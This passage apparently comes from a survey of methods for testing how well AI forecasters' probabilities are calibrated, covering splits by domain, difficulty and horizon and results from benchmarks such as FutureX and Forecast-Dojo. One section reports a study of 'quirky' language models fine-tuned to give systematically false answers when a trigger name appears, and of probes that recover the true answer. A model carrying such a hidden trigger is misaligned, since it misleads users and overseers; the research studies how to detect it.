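In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for the effect of this familiarity in time-series models, which continue a sequence of numbers and are not language models. They compared 13 forecasting methods: four classical statistical methods, three models trained afresh on each dataset, and six pretrained models from the Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai families. The test data came from five domains but formed seven groups of series, because Wikipedia page views came in daily, weekly and monthly versions. All forecasts started from 1 January 2026, after every pretrained model had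 been released, so no model could have memorised the outcomes.

The table compares the best pretrained model with the best classical method in each group. The last column gives the share of outcomes that fell inside the pretrained models' 80% intervals, averaged over the six models. A calibrated model's intervals would contain 80% of outcomes.

| Series | Reduction in error from pretraining | Outcomes inside 80% intervals |
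|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 28.4% | 74% |
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 25.8% | 78% |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 16.9% | 72% |
| Air quality, hourly | 12.6% | 74% |
| Weather, hourly | 12.5% | 74% |
| Exchange rates, daily | not significant | 73% |
| Danish electricity, hourly | −10.6% | 66% |

Pretrained models ranked first in five groups. On electricity, a classical method called Theta came first, though not significantly ahead of the best pretrained models. On exchange rates, the test found no difference among the 13 methods, including one that repeats past values.

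Moghadasi and Ghaderi measured two properties of the series, and neither explained where pretraining helped, although they had expected some property to do so. Weather had the strongest regular cycle but a middling gain. The gains were largest for Wikipedia traffic, which had almost no regular cycle. Exchange rates were as noisy as Wikipedia traffic but showed no gain.

The contents of the training data fitted the results better. TimesFM's developers say that most of its pretraining data are Wikipedia page views, around 100 billion data points running to late 2023. To check whether this mattered, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models against each other on every series. Because all six forecast the same series, differences in difficulty between series cancel out. The TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places above the Chronos models on Wikipedia traffic and only 0.09 places above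 them on everything else. The difference is highly significant (p < 0.00001) but small.

Familiarity with Wikipedia data explains only a modest part of the advantage in the table. Chronos-2, the newest Chronos model, also beat the best classical method by 21% on daily page views and 26% on weekly ones. Either Wikipedia traffic suits pretrained models in general, or the other models' training data also contained a lot of it. Their developers have not disclosed enough to tell which.

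The intervals are more relevant to calibration. Across six models and seven groups, 41 of the 42 sets of intervals contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes, so the pretrained models were almost always overconfident. The classical methods were mostly underconfident. The older TimesFM model's intervals contained only 70% of the outcomes for monthly Wikipedia traffic, a familiar domain. Evidently, a model can be at its most accurate in a familiar domain without being well calibrated there.

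Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that benchmarks should hold out domains according to what each model's training data contain. For language models, outsiders can do this only if the developer has published the data. A model's familiarity with the held-out domain is a legitimate advantage, and an evaluator need not remove it if the target questions concern equally familiar subjects. But it makes the results misleading if, for example, the held-out domain is medicine, which training data cover extensively, and the target questions concern a subject people seldom write about.

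### Other newspapers, later months and unrelated tests

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* tests a language-model forecaster on questions from different news outlets and a later period than those in its training data. Its training set, OpenForesight, contains 52,183 open-ended questions based on articles from *Forbes*, CNN, *Hindustan Times*, Deutsche Welle and *The Irish Times*. About 65% of the answers are names of people or places. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these questions and on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, all from before May 2025. They then tested the model on 302 questions from May to August 2025, based on articles from Al Jazeera, *Time*, *The Independent*, Fox News and NDTV.

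The resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 15 times as many parameters and no such fine-tuning. Training on OpenForesight also raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by 25 percentage points. So the benefits carried over to new outlets and later months. However, the experiment does not leave out a subject, because all ten outlets cover general news. The same procedure also produced both the training and held-out questions.

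The fine-tuned model's calibration also improved on three tests unrelated to forecasting, which is a much larger change of domain: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects). The model might have become better at judging what it knows, but a simpler explanation is that it became less confident in general, which improves calibration wherever a model starts out overconfident. Training on questions that it mostly gets wrong would have this effect, and the model got only about a fifth of the *Guardian* questions right even after training on *Forbes* questions.

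Qwen3-8B starts out very overconfident on hard factual questions. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, ran it without its step-by-step reasoning on a version of SimpleQA, where it got 3.1% of the answers right. Its stated confidence was typically about 68 percentage points away from its true chance of success, so almost any reduction in confidence would improve its calibration there. Testing the model on easy questions, which it already answers correctly more than 90% of the time, would separate the two explanations, because a general loss of confidence would make its calibration on those questions worse.

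The researchers also tried the model on questions that will resolve as late as 2028. With no answers yet, they could check only whether its probabilities were consistent, for example whether the chances of an event happening and not happening added up to 100%. The paper's detailed results show average violations falling by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, although its main text gives 44% and 19%. Consistency between an event and its negation got worse, by 46% and 37%. Evaluators could also run such checks on questions that can never be resolved, but a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still badly calibrated.

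### Calibration or base rates?

Forecasters often score very differently on different topics. In Li and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.126 on weather questions and 0.195 on sport. That gap is several times larger than the difference in average score between any two Claude models they compared. They conclude that a question's category matters far more than the choice among leading models.

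This conclusion is about raw scores, which depend on base rates as well as calibration. A forecaster who always gave the base rate would also score 0.126 on weather if about 15% of those questions resolved yes. A rate that low is quite possible if each market covers one of several temperature ranges, since only one range can be right. Li and colleagues don't publish the base rate or calibration error for each topic, so their results don't show whether Sonnet was better calibrated on weather than on sport.

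They do give a breakdown for Claude Opus that compares earlier questions with later ones, and it shows what a breakdown by topic could reveal. The Brier score improved from 0.207 to 0.193. Reliability, the part due to miscalibration, improved by 0.011, and the questions' own uncertainty fell by 0.018. But resolution got worse by 0.014, which means that Opus was less able to separate likely events from unlikely ones, and the total score doesn't show this.

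Comparing models within one topic avoids the base-rate problem. On geopolitics, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored much worse, at 0.229. But the category contains only 34 questions, so the whole gap could come from four or five that Opus 4.1 got confidently right and Opus 4.6 got confidently wrong, and those questions might concern a single event.

In Lukas Nel's benchmark KalshiBench (2025), as Li and colleagues summarise it, leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi and mostly did worse than the base rate. By contrast, the four Claude models that Li and colleagues tested beat the base rate by 0.024 to 0.033 on Polymarket questions. The two studies used different platforms and models, so the contrast does not show that Kalshi's topics are harder to forecast.

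### Does confidence carry over?

More evidence on transfer comes from research on whether a language model's confidence in its answers to factual or technical questions matches its chance of being correct. The model is not forecasting, but the calibration problem is similar. In an early method, from Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), the researcher asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "True" as its confidence. This needs no fitting, so there is nothing to transfer, but the results can be very uneven. Yang and colleagues adapted the method by asking models in advance whether they could answer each question correctly. For Qwen3-8B, the resulting Brier score was 0.048 on easy mathematics problems and 0.601 on SimpleQA.

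Three papers from 2026 test methods that do need fitting, and at first sight they disagree.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *BaseCal* that training a language model to follow instructions tends to make it overconfident. They take the finished model's answer and measure confidence as the average probability that the original model, before this training, would give to its words. A version that needs less compute estimates these probabilities from the finished model's internal state, using a projection fitted on questions without reference answers. When they fitted the projection on one of four sets of factual questions and tested it on another, the average ECE was practically unchanged. With temperature scaling, which does use reference answers, it worsened by 0.089.

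Yang and colleagues trained *probes*, small models that read a language model's internal activations and predict its chance of answering a question correctly. They measured the true chance by having the language model answer each question 100 times, so a perfect probe would have a Brier score of 0. For each of three language models, they trained probes on each of seven datasets and tested every probe on all seven. Many of the probes failed badly outside the domain they were trained on.

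Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, tested RLCR, a training method that rewards a model for correct answers and penalizes it by the Brier score of its stated confidence. They trained models on either mathematics or programming and tested them on both.

The table compares the average results. The BaseCal and temperature-scaling figures are for Llama 3.1 8B and combine its results on the four datasets with the average change after transfer.

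| Method | Tested on | Measure | Fitted in the same domain or dataset | Fitted elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseCal projection | Factual questions | ECE | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| Temperature scaling | Factual questions | ECE | 0.063 | 0.152 |
| Probes | Facts, mathematics and exams | Brier score | 0.075 | 0.233 |
| RLCR | Programming | ECE | 0.075 | 0.228 |
| RLCR | Mathematics | ECE | 0.159 | 0.170 |

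BaseCal's average error is 0.20 with or without transfer, but temperature scaling is still better calibrated, even after transfer makes it worse. BaseCal's error stays the same because it never uses correct answers, so it cannot learn a success rate from one dataset that is wrong for the next. For the same reason, it cannot correct a model's overconfidence on a particular dataset. On SQuAD, one of the four datasets, its ECE was 0.31 even without transfer.

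The choice of method therefore explains part of the disagreement. The choice of model seems to explain less. Yang and colleagues found that moving a probe to another dataset raised the Brier score by an average of 0.13 for Olmo-3-7B, 0.16 for Qwen3-8B and 0.19 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The increase varied much more with the gap in the language model's accuracy between the two datasets. It averaged 0.05 for gaps of less than 30 percentage points, 0.15 for gaps of 30 to 65 points, and 0.48 for larger gaps.

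Nearly all the largest differences involve SimpleQA, where the models got only 2–4% of the answers right. Without SimpleQA, the average increase was 0.03 between datasets in the same broad domain and 0.07 between datasets in different domains. So a change of domain also has an effect, but a smaller one than a large change in accuracy.

How well a probe transfers also depends on the questions it was trained on. Moving a probe from TriviaQA to SimpleQA raised the Brier score by 0.04, while moving one from SimpleQA to TriviaQA raised it by 0.33. Both datasets consist of factual questions, and the distance between them is the same in both directions, so distance can't explain the difference. The models answered between 49% and 65% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, which gave the probes many examples of both success and failure. A probe trained on SimpleQA has almost only examples of failure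 and tends to predict failure everywhere.

The RLCR results fit the same pattern. The model trained on mathematics got 68% of the mathematics problems right but only 50% of the programming problems, and its calibration on programming was poor. The model trained on programming got 55% of the programming problems and 52% of the mathematics problems right, and it was almost as well calibrated on mathematics as the model trained on mathematics. On programming, the AUC was 0.79 after training on mathematics and 0.82 after training on programming. The mathematics-trained model's confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well, so its poor calibration was probably mainly due to confidence that was too high overall. Fan and colleagues' own method, which reads confidence from the relative probability of two reserved symbols instead of a written number, remained better calibrated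 than RLCR after the same change of domain.

The link with accuracy may be weaker in other settings, as it was in Afrin and Shihab's experiment with judge models. If the link holds for forecasting, it is a problem for unresolvable questions, because nobody knows how often a forecaster is right about them. An evaluator can at least choose held-out domains with a wide range of success rates and measure how large the errors get.

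Training on several domains may reduce the loss. Yang and colleagues trained one probe for Olmo on a mixture of factual questions and mathematics, then tested it on two sets of exam questions, much as in a leave-one-domain-out test. Its Brier scores were 0.130 and 0.114, compared with 0.100 and 0.107 for probes trained on those exams. However, the mixture did not beat the single-domain probes on both exams. On the first, probes trained only on factual questions or only on mathematics did slightly better, at 0.121 and 0.114.

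## Splitting by difficulty

When Yang and colleagues moved their probes from one dataset to another, the loss of calibration grew mainly with the difference in the language model's accuracy between the two. Splitting questions by difficulty deliberately creates such a difference. Researchers usually hold out the harder questions because they believe that questions nobody can check are harder than checkable ones, since forecasters get no feedback on them and often have little evidence.

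Questions that cannot be checked are not always hard. Nobody can check whether California would still be part of the United States if Al Gore had become president in 2001, but we can confidently answer yes. Next month's exchange rate is very hard to forecast but easy to check. A split by difficulty is therefore informative only about questions that are both hard and impossible to check.

### Ways to measure difficulty

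Some measures of difficulty need the correct answer, so an evaluator cannot use them to check whether the held-out questions are about as hard as the target questions.

| Measure | What it requires | Works without an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd uncertainty (how close the crowd's forecast is to 50%) | A market or a panel of forecasters | Yes, though unresolvable questions usually need a panel |
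| Item response theory | Graded answers from many models or people | No |
| Expert ratings | People who know the subject | Yes |
| Steps of search or reasoning | A record of somebody's search, or a worked solution | Yes for searches, no for solutions |
| Features of the question, such as the number of options | The wording, and sometimes past data | Yes |
| The models' own confidence | Their stated or internal probabilities | Yes |
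| Model error | The correct answer | No |

*Item response theory* comes from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of the people or models answering them at the same time. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated difficulty this way for six sets of test questions, using the published results of more than 4,000 language models on each set.

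These estimates agreed little with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and expert ratings. The number of reasoning steps in the solution correlated with estimated difficulty at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. An evaluator who holds out the questions that experts find hard may therefore hold out many that are easy for language models.

Counting searches has a different weakness, because the count depends on who is searching. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a language model to research and forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Training reduced its average from 3.8 searches per question to 2.25, although the questions were no easier.

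Splitting by features of the question avoids this problem. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* describes a points system for choosing hard market questions. A question gains 18 points for having at least 12 options and loses 10 for having two or fewer, and its topic and horizon also affect the score. The points for each feature are a matter of judgment, but anybody could apply the system to a question with no answer.

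Splitting questions by the models' own confidence also requires no answers. In *Calibrated Interpretation*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) split two datasets of requests to a digital assistant, which models had to translate into programs. They counted a request as hard if any of three models had low confidence in its translation. They set the threshold so that a quarter of all confidence scores fell below it, but because the models were unsure about different requests, 40% of one dataset and 50% of the other were labeled hard. The drawback for testing calibration is that a question on which all the models are confidently wrong goes into the easy group.

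### Choosing hard questions by their outcomes

The simplest measure of difficulty, whether the forecaster got the question wrong, is also the most misleading. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability to each of 1,000 events, and 700 of them happen. An evaluator labels the 300 misses "hard" and holds them out. None of those events happened, so the forecaster's calibration error on them is 0.70 and the Brier score is 0.49. All 700 "easy" events happened, so the forecaster looks underconfident by 0.30. Both errors come entirely from sorting the questions by outcome.

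Recalibration would then make the forecasts worse. A map fitted on the 700 easy questions would change 70% to 100%. The Brier score over all 1,000 questions would rise from 0.21 to 0.30, because the forecaster would be certain and wrong on 300 of them.

Using other forecasters' errors only partly solves the problem. If a team with a 90% chance of winning loses, nearly every well-informed forecaster will have been wrong. An item response theory model would rate the question as extremely difficult, although 90% was the right forecast. This matters less for mathematics problems, where wrong answers from thousands of models are good evidence that the problem is hard. In forecasting, widespread error may just mean that something unlikely happened.

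Evaluators can use errors more safely by measuring difficulty on one set of questions and calibration on another. If a question recurs every week, such as which film will earn the most at the box office, the evaluator can rate its difficulty from forecasters' errors in earlier weeks. For one-off events, the evaluator needs a measure of difficulty that can be set before the outcome is known, such as crowd uncertainty.

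Even then, a forecaster who is calibrated overall can look miscalibrated within groups. Suppose a forecaster assigns 50% to each of 1,000 questions, and 500 come true. A better-informed crowd assigns 20% to half of the questions and 80% to the other half, and 100 of the first 500 come true, along with 400 of the second. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated over all 1,000 questions but wrong by 30 percentage points within each group.

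The errors here come from the forecaster knowing less than the crowd, not from luck, since the crowd made its forecasts before the outcomes were known. If the target questions resemble those the crowd put at 20%, the forecaster's 50% forecasts will be 30 points too high. No recalibration map can fix this, because the forecaster gave every question the same probability. Grouping the questions by how far the crowd was from 50% would hide the problem, because the 20% and 80% questions would fall in the same group and their errors would cancel.

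### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for this *hard-easy effect* in eleven language models. They used five existing tests, covering general knowledge, science, logic, reading and the detection of false answers, and a new one called LifeEval. Across all questions, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on the logic test, where they got 59% right, but all except the smallest model were underconfident on the science and reading tests, where they did well.

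Those tests differ in more than difficulty, so LifeEval varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have reached, and the model guesses the age at which they will die. The model then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Michael and colleagues calculated the true probability from official US life tables and defined a question's difficulty as 1 minus the highest probability any guess could have of being that close. This definition doesn't depend on when any particular person died, so it avoids choosing hard questions by their outcomes.

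For guesses within one year, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they gave an average of 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. From the first range to the second, the true probability rose by 82 points, but the models' confidence rose by only 46.

The usual explanation for the hard-easy effect is *regression to the mean*. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it varies less with difficulty than accuracy does. Suppose a forecaster has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 50% chance on the other half, but cannot tell them apart and says 70% each time. The forecaster is calibrated overall, but 20 points overconfident on the hard questions and 20 points underconfident on the easy ones. The effect therefore need not come from vanity or a desire to sound sure.

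On LifeEval, however, each question stated the number of years, which indicated how hard it was. Some models used this information much better than others. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose with difficulty. A value of 0 means a model's confidence fell as fast as its chance of success, and a value near 1 means its confidence hardly fell. The average was 0.17 for the five models marketed as reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3, at 0.996, was about as confident on hard questions as on easy ones. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect may be smaller in current models.

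Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme found a similar pattern in a model that translates questions into database queries. Its calibration error was about twice as large for the most complex queries as for easy ones. The difficulty labels were based on which functions the correct query used, not on the model's errors, but assigning them still required knowing that query.

The effect makes it risky to fit a recalibration map on easy questions, and the kind of map matters. LifeEval's averages give a rough illustration. An evaluator could turn 80.5% into the correct 92% on the easiest questions by adding about 1.02 to the log-odds of every forecast. The same correction would raise the 34.2% on the hardest questions to 59%, much further from the true 9.6%. Temperature scaling with a constant of 0.58 would also turn 80.5% into 92%, but it moves forecasts away from 50% in both directions, so it would lower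 34.2% to 24%. An evaluator with results from only the easy questions could not tell which map was better.

### Difficulty levels in FutureX

FutureX, a benchmark that collects new forecasting questions every week, sorts them into levels without using their outcomes. *FutureX* (2025), the paper that introduced it, defines four:

- Level 1 has fewer than four options, as in whether the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum will go up or down on a given day.
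- Level 2 has many options, and more than one may be correct.
- Level 3 has no options and concerns something that changes slowly, such as which films will be in the top ten of a ticket-sales list.
- Level 4 has no options and concerns something volatile, such as the value of one day's purchases on a stock exchange link.

The paper tested 25 models and agents on questions from July and August 2025. Scores fell steadily from Level 1 to Level 4, which the paper presents as strong support for its levels. But each type of question has its own scoring rule. A random guess between two options on Level 1 is right half the time, while a numerical forecast on Level 4 scores nothing if it misses by more than one standard deviation of the past week's values, so scores would probably fall from Level 1 to Level 4 even if forecasters understood all the events equally well.

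Results from 2026 do not always follow the same order. The table shows scores out of 100 from *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*. The first two rows are scores on 61 past questions, with a filter to keep later information out of the searches. The other two are scores on live questions for FutureGPTv1, a system that runs several copies of GPT-5.4.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
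|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without search | 66.7 | 21.6 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 with search | 70.0 | 66.8 | 12.6 | 22.5 |
| FutureGPTv1, third week of April | 84.2 | 50.3 | 42.6 | 51.0 |
| FutureGPTv1, fourth week of April | 42.9 | 69.2 | 54.1 | 32.7 |

Search tripled GPT-5.4's score on Level 2 but barely changed it on Level 1, so the difference in difficulty between levels depends on the forecaster's tools. All six models tested with search did worse on Level 3 than on Level 4, although Level 3 had only nine questions. In the fourth week of April, FutureGPTv1 did worse on Level 1 than on Levels 2 and 3. The live scores change from week to week partly because each week has different questions.

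None of these scores measures calibration, because systems tested on FutureX submit answers without probabilities. An evaluator could test calibration by also asking each system how likely its answer is to be correct. This would put the levels on a common scale, because stated confidence and the share of correct answers mean the same thing at every level, as long as the evaluator defines what counts as correct.

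The definitions of the difficulty levels only partly apply to unresolvable questions. The number of options is always available, but measuring volatility requires past values, which exist for stock prices but not for somebody's private intentions.

### Questions the market had not settled

Afifi and colleagues tested probability forecasts on harder questions. They used 265 resolved Polymarket questions with prices between 10% and 90% on the as-of date. Before the test, they set apart the 104 with prices between 30% and 70% as the uncertain group. Their trained model and four models from Anthropic and Google could search for evidence but not see the price.

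The table gives Brier scores, counting a refusal as a forecast of 50%. The last column follows from the other two.

| Forecaster | All 265 questions | 104 uncertain questions | Other 161 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.189 | 0.232 | 0.161 |
| Afifi and colleagues' trained model | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.241 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 | 0.240 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

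Every real forecaster did worse on the uncertain questions, and the market's score worsened most, by 0.071. This is largely a result of the split, since a calibrated forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is at least 0.21 for prices between 30% and 70% and at most 0.21 for the others. Relative to the market, the models did better on the uncertain questions. The trained model trailed the market by 0.042 on these and by 0.080 on the rest, presumably because the market had less of an advantage when its price was closer to 50%.

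Afifi and colleagues emphasize that their model's lead over the others was largest on the uncertain questions. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 grew from 0.002 to 0.007, which is too little to mean much with 104 questions. All five models would have scored better on the uncertain questions by predicting 50% every time (last row).

That comparison also gives some evidence about calibration on the uncertain questions, although the paper reports calibration error only for the full set. A calibrated forecaster's expected score is the average of p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25, however hard the questions are. On the uncertain questions, the trained model exceeded this limit by 0.024 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the worst of the five, by 0.069. The standard error for 104 questions is probably around 0.03, so the first excess could easily be chance, but the second probably reflects overconfidence.

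More generally, crowd uncertainty doesn't distinguish between two kinds of difficult question. Some, like a coin toss, are uncertain even to the best-informed forecaster, so 50% is an excellent forecast. Others have a nearly certain answer that is hard to work out. Holding out markets priced near 50% selects mostly the first kind and favours cautious forecasters. If the target questions are mostly of the second kind, such as whether a company hid a defect that left many scattered traces, the split will test the wrong skill.

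### Training on easy questions

Difficulty also matters for training, because easy questions are often the only ones with reliable answers. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that language models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. If that result holds, the lack of answers to the hardest questions would matter much less.

Kordi and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They divided each of six question sets into ten equal bins by difficulty, then fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models on one bin at a time and tested each on the other nine. Training helped most on bins of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and with large gaps accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model without fine-tuning. Training on the hardest questions did not reliably help on easy ones either.

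Several differences help explain the disagreement. Hase and colleagues relied partly on human measures of difficulty, which can class questions as hard even when models answer them easily. They also used only a few levels of difficulty, so their easy and hard questions may have been closer in difficulty. Kordi and colleagues note that the earlier paper also found signs of weaker transfer when the gap in difficulty was large.

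The two papers also make different comparisons. Hase and colleagues compared training on easy questions with training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compared training with no training. If neither kind of training helps much, training on easy data can work as well as training on hard data and still be of little use. This seems to have happened on ARC, a set of school science questions, where Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from training on any difficulty bin.

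The smallest dataset also has only 756 questions, or about 76 in each of the ten bins, so the measured accuracy in one bin has a standard error of up to 6 percentage points. The general decline with distance is more reliable than any single result because it appeared in several datasets and across models of different sizes.

Both papers measure accuracy, and calibration need not carry over along with it, because the right amount of confidence changes with the success rate.

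### Probes trained on easy questions

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a probe trained on easy questions can detect what a model knows about hard ones, even when the model's answers are false. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, making 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the question included the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it included the name Bob. For example, when Bob's name appears in an addition problem, the models accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

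They ranked the questions in each set by a different measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in an addition problem or the population of a city. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. To succeed, a probe has to give the correct answer rather than Bob's.

The best method reached an average AUC of 0.79. Probes trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained on correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87 on her hard ones. The best method therefore closed about 75% of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87, but the share varied widely. It was 92% for judging whether reviews were positive and 40% for a set of science questions.

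Mallen and colleagues also tried methods that need no correct answers for training. One trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to about 100%. In principle, it could also learn from questions that cannot be checked. But it closed 54% of the gap when trained only on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's and the hard ones.

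These results are encouraging for unresolvable questions about facts that a model may already know. But for future events, a probe can at best recover the model's own estimate of what will happen. AUC also doesn't measure calibration, so a probe that ranks hard questions well may still give probabilities that need correcting, and nobody can fit that correction without the answers to those questions.

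## Splitting by forecast horizon

People who plan for the 2050s cannot wait to see whether their forecasters were right, but they can use a split by horizon as a stand-in. The evaluator might fit the recalibration map on questions that resolve within a month, drop those that take one to six months, and hide the answers to those that take longer. The horizon should come from the question's deadline, because sorting by resolution date would fill the short-range group with events that happened early.

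### Accuracy falls even when calibration holds

Long-range forecasts are usually less accurate because much of the evidence does not exist yet, and recalibration cannot fix that. Suppose half of a large set of events will happen, and a forecaster has zero calibration error at every horizon. A week ahead, the forecaster can sort the events into a group at 90% and a group at 10%, for a Brier score of 0.09. Six months ahead, the forecaster can manage only 70% and 30%, for a score of 0.21. Ten years ahead, the forecaster gives every event 50%, for a score of 0.25.

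For a calibrated forecaster, the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition is zero, which leaves an expected Brier score of

o(1 − o) − Var(p),

where o is the share of events that happen and Var(p) is the variance of the forecasts. As the horizon grows, honest forecasts move closer to the base rate, the variance shrinks and the score gets worse.

Now suppose the forecaster still says 90% and 10% six months ahead, when the true rates are 70% and 30%. The score rises from 0.09 to 0.25, with 0.12 of the increase due to missing evidence and 0.04 to overconfidence. A recalibration map fitted on the one-week forecasts would not correct the overconfidence, because those forecasts were already calibrated.

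### The same events or different ones

An evaluator can vary the horizon by forecasting the same question on several dates, such as six months, one month and one week before an election. The topic, wording and outcome stay the same, which keeps the uncertainty term the same, so any change in the score comes from the forecasts.

The other design sorts different questions by horizon. It needs only one forecast per question, but questions that resolve quickly often concern different subjects from those that resolve slowly. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to every question, and 80% of the sports events and 60% of the political ones happen, whatever the horizon. A difference in the mix of subjects between horizons would then look like an effect of horizon.

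| Horizon | Sport | Politics | Events that happened | Error of the 80% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 64 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 76% | 4 points |
| Long | 16 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 64% | 16 points |

The error is zero in sport and 20 points in politics at both horizons. The overall error is four times as large at the longer horizon only because the mix of topics changes. Comparing the horizons within each topic would show this, if each topic has enough questions at both horizons.

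Repeating the same questions at different horizons causes another problem when the evaluator also fits a map. Fitting the map to a forecast made a week before an election uses the election result, which is also the answer to the forecast made six months before. The evaluator can avoid this by splitting the events in half, fitting the map to late forecasts about one half, and scoring both late and early forecasts about the other. The degradation is the difference between those two scores, which cover the same events.

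### How a model's age limits the horizon

In a clean test, the forecast starts no earlier than the model's knowledge cutoff and the outcome is already known, so the horizon cannot be longer than the time since the cutoff.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a cutoff of June 2024 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, December 2025 for GPT-5.5 and February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol. As of early December 2026, their longest clean horizons are therefore about 30, 12 and 10 months. Evaluators can test long-range forecasting only on models that newer ones have surpassed.

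Questions also become scarce as the forecast horizon approaches the limit. With 12 months of clean time, an evaluator can start one-month questions at any point in the first 11 months, but has to start 11-month questions in the first month. Those long questions all cover nearly the same period, so one war or recession could affect most of them.

Splitting questions by date does not by itself test forecasts over longer horizons. A developer might train on questions that resolved before March and test on later ones, but if every question ran for a few weeks, the model has practised forecasting a few weeks ahead and the test measures the same skill in a later period. Forecast-Dojo uses a split like this, with training events that opened and closed between June 2025 and February 2026. Ye and colleagues excluded events that crossed the boundary between the training and test periods. The test events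 opened and closed between March and May 2026, so no test forecast can look more than three months ahead.

As a trial, they fine-tuned a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on records of a larger model researching and forecasting the training events. Its Brier score on the test events improved from 0.924 to 0.749. Dividing the probability equally among the possible answers would score 0.771. The training improved forecasts of later events, but the result is no evidence about longer horizons. Much of the gain may have come from reduced overconfidence, since the original model did far worse than equal guessing.

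### Replaying the same events

In Forecast-Dojo's main experiment, twelve models forecast 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket. They forecast each event on at least three dates, with access to a news archive that stops at the forecast date. Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors over all possible answers, so scores run from 0 to 2 and a yes-or-no forecast of 50% scores 0.5. The table gives average scores for the first and last thirds of each event's forecasts.

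| Forecaster | First third | Last third |
|---|---|---|
| Models with research tools | 0.670 | 0.606 |
| Models without tools | about 0.77 | about 0.77 |
| Market price | 0.597 | 0.438 |

As a control, models without tools forecast the same events on the same dates but received no news. Their scores did not improve as the outcome approached. With tools, the average score improved by 0.071 between dates when a lot of new evidence had appeared and by only 0.007 when little had. The number of days left therefore seems to matter mainly because it affects how much evidence is available. Even with tools, the models improved only about 40% as much as the market did.

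The way Ye and colleagues chose events probably exaggerates these gains. They kept an event with a quiet market only if its price had moved, on balance, toward the eventual outcome. They also required the archive to contain enough evidence for an informed forecast. This requirement and a check for leaked answers cut the test events from 378 to 230. Forecasters facing unresolvable questions often have no such evidence.

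The horizons are also short. The number of forecasts per event is roughly the square root of the number of available days, with a minimum of three. Only three forecasts were made for 163 of the 230 events, so most events probably lasted about two weeks or less.

Ye and colleagues do not break down calibration error by stage, but their scores without tools give indirect evidence about calibration. A calibrated forecaster should never expect to do worse than equal guessing, which scores 0.771. Without tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.805, Nemotron 3 Super 0.882 and gpt-oss-120b 0.896, so all three were probably overconfident. The improvement with tools from 0.670 to 0.606 could come from better evidence, better calibration or both.

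Prophet Arena, a benchmark based on the prediction market Kalshi, also repeats its forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes a schedule that places each new forecast halfway between the previous one and the market's close. An event first forecast 32 days ahead is forecast again at 16, 8, 4 and 2 days, and so on. Brier scores for both the models and the market generally improved as resolution approached. Several leading models beat the market far in advance, but the market overtook them near the end because its prices reflected breaking news faster.

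The models saw the market price before answering, so their long-range advantage is less impressive than it sounds. They only had to improve on that price, and unresolvable questions usually don't have one.

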